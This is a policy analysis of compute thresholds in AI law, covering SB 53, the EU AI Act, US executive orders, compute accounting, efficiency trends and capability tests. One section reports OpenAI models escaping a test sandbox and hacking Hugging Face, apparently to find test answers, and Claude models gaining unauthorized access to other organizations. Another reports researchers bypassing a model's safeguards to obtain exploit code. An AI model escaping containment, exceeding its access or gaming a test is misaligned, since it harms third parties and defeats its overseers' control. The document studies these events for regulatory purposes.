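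This can matter a lot in reinforcement learning, where the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the standard estimates of 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. At those rates, training updates account for three quarters of these operations if the developer trains on every generated token, but less than a quarter if it trains on only one in ten.

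AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took only 10^11, so a count limited to training updates would have missed more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues would include the search because the games were useful mainly for training that particular version of the program.

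In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and measuring it again for every new version seemed wasteful. But DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting reinforcement learning. The change was sensible, and it suggests that statutes shouldn't fix too many details of how compute is counted.

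Developers also use models to generate training data, called synthetic data. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate this data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because it is much like any other dataset. They concede, however, that the AI Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the total.

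The exception for public data could let a developer lower its compute count by publishing data it generated. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) discusses a similar loophole. It would generally exempt free, open resources, but suggests that regulators could still count those the developer released within, say, the previous six months. It also proposes a separate cost threshold that triggers duties by itself, because a developer can save compute by paying people to write data instead of generating it.

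Discarded runs are harder to attribute to a particular model. A company may train dozens of small models to find a good method and use none of them in the product. The European Commission excludes this computing when it helps the final model only through what people learned from it. Casper and colleagues would count all of a project's computing, since developers could otherwise label large parts of it as research. The Commission's rule seems more workable, because one experiment may inform ten later models, with no obvious way to divide its computing among them.

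Whether to count compute used for safety work is also disputed. The European Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations, but counts anything that updates the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would also exempt training done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the law doesn't discourage such training. Erben and colleagues reject such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable. The choice would make little difference unless safety training used a large share of the total compute.

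The Commission also excludes the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, which makes the treatment of derivative models more important.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula should count only these active parameters, because the chips do no computation with the rest. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly make it a frontier model in California.

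Low-precision arithmetic stores numbers with fewer digits, which lets the same chip do more operations per second. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues report that, at the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers, so counting operations equally is reasonable for the formats in common use. But the hardware method requires the chip's peak speed for the format used in training. Using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would roughly halve the estimate.

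Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models, but they base that number on energy use, so it doesn't fit a law that counts operations. The EU's threshold, unlike California's, refers only to floating-point operations, which leaves more room for argument about unusual number formats.

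### How far the totals can differ

A hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters, all of them active. The developer pre-trains it on 24 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 6 trillion tokens and trains on all of them. An older model of the same size generated 20 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, most of which the developer rejected. Discarded runs took another 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

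| Computing | Operations | Running total | Whose count ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 | Heim and Koessler |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 | Erben and colleagues |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.16 × 10^26 | European Commission |
| Discarded runs | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.31 × 10^26 | Casper and colleagues |

The largest total is 1.8 times the smallest. All four are far above the EU's threshold, so the choice of total makes no difference there, but in California it determines whether the model is a frontier model. SB 53's definition expressly includes reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25. But it doesn't specify whether generating synthetic data is part of the "original training run", and the model is in the category only if that compute counts. The definition also doesn't address discarded runs,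 specify which of the two estimation methods to use, or set a margin of error.

For a company that keeps building larger models, these gaps mostly affect when it enters the category. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a factor of 1.8 is about five months of growth. The gaps matter more for a company that trains one model near the threshold and then stops, or one that plans its training to stay just below the threshold.

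California could fill most of these gaps without changing the threshold. It could adopt the Commission's counting rules, so that companies would not also have to keep two sets of figures. It could also require the itemized reports that Casper and colleagues propose, in which a developer lists the compute for each activity and justifies anything it leaves out. Officials could then recalculate the total if the state later changed what counts.

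## Which models does a compute threshold miss, and which does it catch by mistake?

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do, so a compute threshold misses some dangerous models and catches some harmless ones. Better counting rules would not fix this larger problem. The evidence that thresholds miss dangerous models became much stronger in 2026, but the argument that they catch harmless ones still rests largely on forecasts.

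### The falling cost of a given ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better network designs, better training data and better ways of adjusting the parameters. Suppose these improvements divide the compute needed for a fixed ability by g each year. An ability that takes C operations today will then take

C / g^t

operations after t years. With g = 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. A model with that ability can then stay below the EU's threshold for systemic risk as well as California's.

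The best-known estimate of g comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is h months, g = 2^(12/h). The table starts from an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

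| Halving time | g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. At the middle rate, training a model to whatever ability the drafters associated with that threshold would take only about 4 × 10^24 operations by December 2026.

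This calculation is rough. Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking may fall at a different rate. The formula also assumes that every developer knows the latest methods, but the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Finally, g may change over time. If it were 3 for two years and then 10 in the third, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 90 instead of 27.

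Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic replied with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas ordinary scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

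METR's result is good evidence that old estimates of g are now too low, but it doesn't supply a new value. Suppose that before 2026 developers used four times as many operations each year and needed a third as many for the same result, so that progress was equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. If the same scaling law still held, progress seven times faster would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 36 million (12^7) every year, which is absurd. More likely the law itself changed, perhaps because new methods gain more from each extra operation, or because the training data came to resemble the text OpenAI used for the measurement, its own code. METR's result also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

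More efficient training does not by itself put the most capable models below a compute threshold. A company that learns to train three times as efficiently can make the same model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to make a better one. If the leading companies always made the better model, the threshold would miss only models that were catching up with theirs. Many defenders of compute thresholds expected roughly this.

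### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. AI companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors.

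*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that the figure includes training after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. This matters because California's definition includes it too. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of its Opus model used less. The word "most" in the disclosure is compatible with that guess, so the disclosure doesn't show that the year's best model was below the threshold.

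California's category misses models at or near the frontier in the ordinary sense of the word. Under SB 53, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model that used 8 × 10^25 operations, even if the company's other models made it a large frontier developer. A less efficient rival could have to publish one for a weaker model that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The Legislature could have avoided this. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the compute threshold, but legislators removed them to address opponents' objections, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Their failure to foresee the result is understandable, because public estimates of Claude's compute in September 2025 were too high.

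McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms as well as added compute, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. If so, the compute needed for a dangerous ability could fall quickly even if the largest training runs hardly grew. This makes backslashN pessimistic about international agreements. Some proposals would let companies publish their better methods, assuming that governments could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. That assumption fails if smaller, unmonitored clusters are already enough.

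### Compute spent on answers

A training total also leaves out inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A model can reason at length before it replies, or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold and the one in Biden's order both ignore inference. It gives an illustration in which a model trained with 10^24 operations matches one trained with 10^26 by working longer on each answer.

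Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a 50,000-token attempt takes about 10^16 operations. All 50 attempts then take about 5 × 10^17 operations, which is one twenty-millionth of a training run of 10^25 operations.

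Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one succeeded. A program can check a mathematical proof, and an attacker finds out quickly whether a break-in worked. Checking a recipe for a dangerous pathogen takes slow laboratory work, so 50 candidate recipes are much less useful than one good one. A model's attempts are also rarely independent, because a gap in its knowledge spoils all of them. Repeated attempts at inference therefore weaken compute thresholds more for cyberattacks and mathematics than for biological weapons.

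Legislators could try to add inference compute to the total, but it depends on how people use the model. The developer does not know before release how long users will let the model work, and this may change every month. A running total would mostly measure popularity. If the same model generated a trillion tokens a day for its customers, it would use 10^25 operations in 50 days, even if every answer were harmless.

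Ansari would instead regulate inference directly, and rates twenty ways to do so, including monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen of them use technology that at least one major provider already sells or runs. None is adequate when a well-resourced state runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Monitoring individual questions also intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run. These measures could supplement a training threshold, but they need a cooperating provider, which a person running a small model at home doesn't have.

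Software around a model can add abilities too. A company can turn a model of modest ability into a capable agent by giving it tools, a lasting memory and a program that keeps it working towards a goal. The agent's abilities then depend partly on that program, which can change without any new training, so a compute threshold for models can't account for the change.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. At least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, left the isolated test environment and reached the open internet. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

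The models carried out about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

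SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) notes the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The two explanations of which part of the law excluded the hack lead to different remedies.

The first concerns harm. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the law mostly limits the term to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in did neither. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is injured, and the exclusion is for evaluations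 designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than escape, so a lawyer could dispute whether the exclusion applies. Even if it doesn't, the clause requires deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

McCandlish gave the other explanation, that the law missed the incident because it relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. That would be true if OpenAI's models had used less compute than that, but OpenAI, like most of its competitors, does not disclose the figure. The harm requirement was enough to exclude the incident regardless of compute, so the state would have received no report even if both models had used 10^28 operations or the threshold had been 10^25.

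The incident is therefore better evidence against the law's definition of a reportable incident than against its definition of a frontier model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that the state should have adopted SB 1047. That bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But its final version had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so it would have helped only if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

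OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wrote that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect against models that get around a company's internal security. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it fits other kinds of incident less well, such as a model copying itself to a rented server without taking anybody's data.

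*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's report on the law's first year, also concludes that California must ensure companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to write recommendations on incident reporting, shutdowns and mandatory independent checks (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The resulting report of November 18 followed what Newsom called dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms.

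The November report recommends that the state expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for "all AI companies". It also recommends independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Taken literally, standards for all companies would still cover a model that is efficient enough to fall below the 10^26 line, like most of 2026's Claude models. But they would also cover a small firm that builds a chatbot for dentists, and legislators would have to decide which standards should apply to it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the recommendations with the Legislature in January.

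### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, had predicted much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that risk does not rise steadily with compute, and that thresholds ignore what developers can gain at inference. A law that assumes a fixed relationship would therefore fail to reduce risk.

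One of Hooker's examples compares Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, with Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024. Llama was better despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens) and about 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama (8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens). So the better model used about a fifth of the compute, which is a large reduction for seven months but much smaller than the reduction in size. Falcon was also inefficient for its day, and one pair of models can't establish a trend.

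Defenders of thresholds can accept most of Hooker's evidence. Among models trained at the same time with similar methods, more compute still tends to produce a more capable model. The counterexamples mostly compare an older model with a newer one, so they show that a threshold becomes outdated, but it could still work well for a year or two.

Another reply is that compute should serve only as a first filter. In Ansari's reading, the literature has settled on this view, and even writers sympathetic to thresholds consider them useful but insufficient.

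This reply works well against the charge that compute is crude, because a filter can be crude if someone looks more closely at what it catches. It is much weaker against Hooker's point about efficiency, because nobody looks more closely at the models the filter misses, and in California it missed most of the year's Claude models. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the threshold is lower and the Commission can designate capable models below it.

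Hooker's critique also leaves open what to measure instead. A broader index of risk could include a model's test results, its users and the tools it can operate. Most of these facts are unavailable before training, so compute would probably remain part of the index.

### Harmless models above the line

The Center for Data Innovation objects instead that thresholds are coming to cover too many models. Epoch AI has projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so, as the Center notes, the threshold would cover many more than the handful of systems it was meant for. The Center calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose risks far short of catastrophic.

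Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, similarly gave a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also expected the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise each year.

It is difficult to judge these forecasts two years before that date, but they look reasonable for the EU's threshold. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon be over the threshold, which fits a rapid rise. The forecasts for 10^26 are less well supported. Forecasters have to estimate the compute of most leading models from outside the companies, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they misclassified at least some models. If forecasters extrapolate from estimates that are too high,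 they will predict too many models above the threshold.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A fixed compute threshold will cover more models every year unless this growth stops.

But a threshold catches a model by mistake only if the model lacks the dangerous ability that the law is about, so the number of covered models doesn't measure the number of mistakes. At g = 3, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 would be as capable as one trained with 3^5 × 10^26, or about 2.4 × 10^28, using 2025 methods. If a model trained with 10^26 operations was capable enough to regulate in 2025, each of the 200 models in 2030 will be too, provided its developer keeps up with current methods. The extra models would then give regulators a heavy workload,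 but the threshold would be right to cover them.

That argument has a weak point, since nobody showed that 10^26 was a dangerous amount of compute. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the figure. An ability can also become less dangerous with time. A model that could find serious flaws in most software in 2026 might find few in 2030, if programmers had used similar models to fix those flaws. In that case the law could stop covering older or weaker models.

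The clearest mistaken catches are models whose developers used a lot of compute inefficiently. Suppose a company trains a foundation model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but uses three-year-old methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a current developer could get the same result with 4.4 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 would still treat the company's model as a frontier model, while in the EU the provider could use poor test results to rebut the presumption. The expense should keep such cases rare, but a government-funded project or a newcomer might well produce one.

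### 10^25 or 10^26?

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. 凤凰网 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He put leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and argued that the rules would reach start-ups and independent developers with less capable models. Well-funded companies could absorb the cost more easily and would gain an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

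Sacks is right that start-ups can afford such a model. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $3.5 million in 2026, which is less than many start-ups raise. A threshold of 10^25 with no other condition would put a start-up that trained such a model in the same category as OpenAI.

Anthropic's proposal is also limited to large developers. If "large" means what it does in SB 53, a start-up with revenue below $500 million would have no new obligations. The objection would then hold only against a version of the rule that lowers the threshold for all developers, or if legislators later dropped the size condition. Hashim and colleagues report that critics signed a statement in November accusing Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Large companies do bear compliance costs more easily than small ones, but a rule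 that exempts small companies would do little to keep them out of the market.

The figure of 10^27 also supports Sacks's argument less than it seems to. The largest models may well use that much compute, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26, which is less than ten times 10^25. Sacks measures the frontier by the biggest training run, and efficient developers no longer need one that big to reach it.

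Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25, would bring in far fewer than ten times as many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that a little more than twice as many models will exceed 10^25 as 10^26 in 2028, at both the low and high ends of their range. Doubling the number of regulated models seems a small burden if developers only have to publish a report. The burden would be larger if California adopted mandatory testing, and the case for 10^25 would then depend on having some way to remove harmless models from the category.

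European advice has gone the other way. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 so that the category would include only the most advanced models. Keeping it that small means raising the threshold as training runs grow. Anthropic wants to cover models with a certain level of ability, which would require lowering the threshold as methods improve. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the two thresholds would move apart by a factor of 12 each year. To choose between them, a legislature must first decide whether the category is for the leading models of the day or for every model that can do serious harm.

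## Can a law define a category by what a model can do?

A legislature that wants to cover every model able to do serious harm could use a capability-based definition, which names that ability and requires a test for it. Canada's rule for crops with novel traits works in much the same way. Capability is a more direct measure of potential harm than training compute, and the definition doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. If California had defined frontier models by hacking ability, the category would have included any 2026 Claude model that hacked well enough, even one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and would have excluded a weak model trained inefficiently with more than that.

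Capability-based definitions come in three forms. Under an absolute test, a model falls in the category if it gives material help with a stated harm, such as making a biological weapon. Under a relative test, it falls in the category if it matches the most advanced models of the day. The third form is a list of named models. AI companies mostly use absolute tests, the EU uses a relative one, and in June 2026 the US government used a list.

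### Absolute tests in company frameworks

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has any of those abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy that year concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic then had to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous requests more strictly.

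No benchmark directly measures significant help, so before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4, about two and a half times the internet-only score. Anthropic also asked experts to question the models and ran automated tests of laboratory knowledge.

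The trial didn't settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The average scores for the internet-only group and the Opus group each had a margin of 13 percentage points, so Opus 4 might have multiplied scores by as little as 1.3 (50/38) or as much as 6.3 (76/12). Drafting a good plan is also much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the stricter precautions but applied them to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason.

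A company can resolve such doubts however it likes, but a law has to assign the burden of proof. If a statute covered models that significantly help novices build weapons, a regulator with Anthropic's results would have struggled to prove that Opus 4 was one of them. If it covered every model whose developer could not show that the model didn't give such help, Opus 4 would have been covered and Sonnet 4's status would have been debatable. An uncertain test works better when the company that wants to sell the product has to supply the evidence, as with crops and drugs.

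### A relative line moves

The EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve, and so does the bar for calling a model "frontier" in the ordinary sense. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls this ordinary sense "a moving relative benchmark".

To apply a relative test, officials need a scale on which to compare models that may have taken different tests. The research group Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining the results of many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is roughly

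1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published results, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150.

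A hypothetical law covers every model that scores within 10 points of the current best on such an index. In this example, the best score rises by 15 points a year, and experts have established that models above 150 points give serious help to people building weapons.

| Year | Best score | Legal line | Model X (155 points) | Model Y (165 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 145 | Covered | Not yet built |
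| 2 | 170 | 160 | Not covered | Not yet built |
| 3 | 185 | 175 | Not covered | Not covered |

Model X leaves the category after a year, although it is as dangerous as before. Model Y is more dangerous than X, but the law never covers it because better models already exist when it comes out. By the third year, a developer can release any model scoring up to 174 points without any duties.

A relative line still has advantages. It keeps the number of regulated models manageable, and it covers new abilities for which nobody has written a test. CSIS observes that existing voluntary frameworks had not anticipated the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. A relative test would cover such a model because it was among the best. Dropping older models from the category may also be right if defences have improved since those models came out, but a year passing doesn't prove that defences have improved.

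A legislature could keep these advantages by letting the line fall automatically but requiring an official decision to raise it. In the example, the line would stay at 145 until officials found that models at that level were no longer dangerous. X would remain in the category and Y would join it. But the number of covered models would keep growing, so officials would have to review the line regularly.

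A composite score also averages over abilities that matter for different dangers. Two models can both score 160 points when one is excellent at hacking and the other is much better at chemistry. The score also depends on which benchmarks someone chooses to include, so adding five more coding tests would favour models that are good at coding. Pheneticists, who classified organisms by overall similarity, had the same problem when choosing which traits to count, such as feathers and hair. A composite score is a reasonable way to find the leading models, but a law about cyberattacks should use a test of hacking ability.

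### Mythos and the list of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The company considered it too risky to release widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for cyber defence, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

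Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation but by May was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

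On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

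A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the firms in Project Glasswing. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that detect risky requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both products, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls for such a purpose.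 According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

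Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so it had a reason to play down the finding. But if its tests are right, the list missed several models that could do what prompted the order. The government may have been more worried about what else the bypass might let users do, since the model underlying Fable was far better at hacking than Haiku. That would be a good reason to act quickly, but Amazon's demonstration was weak evidence that the bypass allowed anything more.

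The dispute is also about what counts as help. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for the severity of such bypasses. Its first criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This criterion is sensible for deciding which flaw to fix first, but would be risky as a legal definition of a dangerous model. If novices complete 25% of the steps in an attack with only the internet, 60% with model A and 62% with model B, then B is 37 percentage points better than the internet alone but only 2 points better than A. A law that compared each model with those already on sale would regulate A and exempt B. Danger could then grow in small steps, like the changes in a chain of 510(k) implants, so the law needs a fixed baseline.

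On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts these at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both products on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

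The government thus restored Mythos before Fable, even though Mythos has the same abilities and fewer safeguards. This order makes sense because Mythos went only to vetted organizations, but it also means officials were weighing users and safeguards as well as capability, which a capability test alone would not require. A statute can separate these questions by basing the category on tests of the model without its safeguards, then taking safeguards and users into account when setting duties.

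The list was short, but companies not on it took notice. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on June 26, and got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary programme has therefore become a licensing system in practice. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies go to court. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process with clear technical grounds.

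Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress's critique. Reporters have reported that the framework exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*) and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release (Axios, 2026, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*).

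An exemption for cheap open models fits badly with a definition based on hacking ability. A low price doesn't make a model worse at hacking, and a company can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. The exemption may save small developers some work, but a simple test of hacking ability would also save them work, with less risk.

### How much a score depends on the tester

An official who measures a model's ability has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and computing time to try to get a model to show what it can do. Some of the clearest comparisons of elicitation methods are a few years old, but each used the same model throughout, so training doesn't explain the differences in measured ability.

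| Model and task | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model from 2022, school arithmetic | Prompt told it to think step by step | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024), real software bugs | Tools for searching, editing and running code | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024), abstract puzzles | About 172 times as much computing per puzzle | 75.7% | 87.5% |

If a law set the threshold for a category at fixing 10% of the bugs, GPT-4 Turbo would have met it with the tools but fallen far short without them. The law therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the score. The test should allow at least the tools and computing that a determined attacker could obtain, because an attacker will not keep to the developer's default settings.

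Better tools can also raise a model's score after the test. A model might score 8% in March and 14% in June, when someone publishes better software for running it. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A single test before release would miss these gains, so developers would have to retest their models at intervals, including models they no longer improve.

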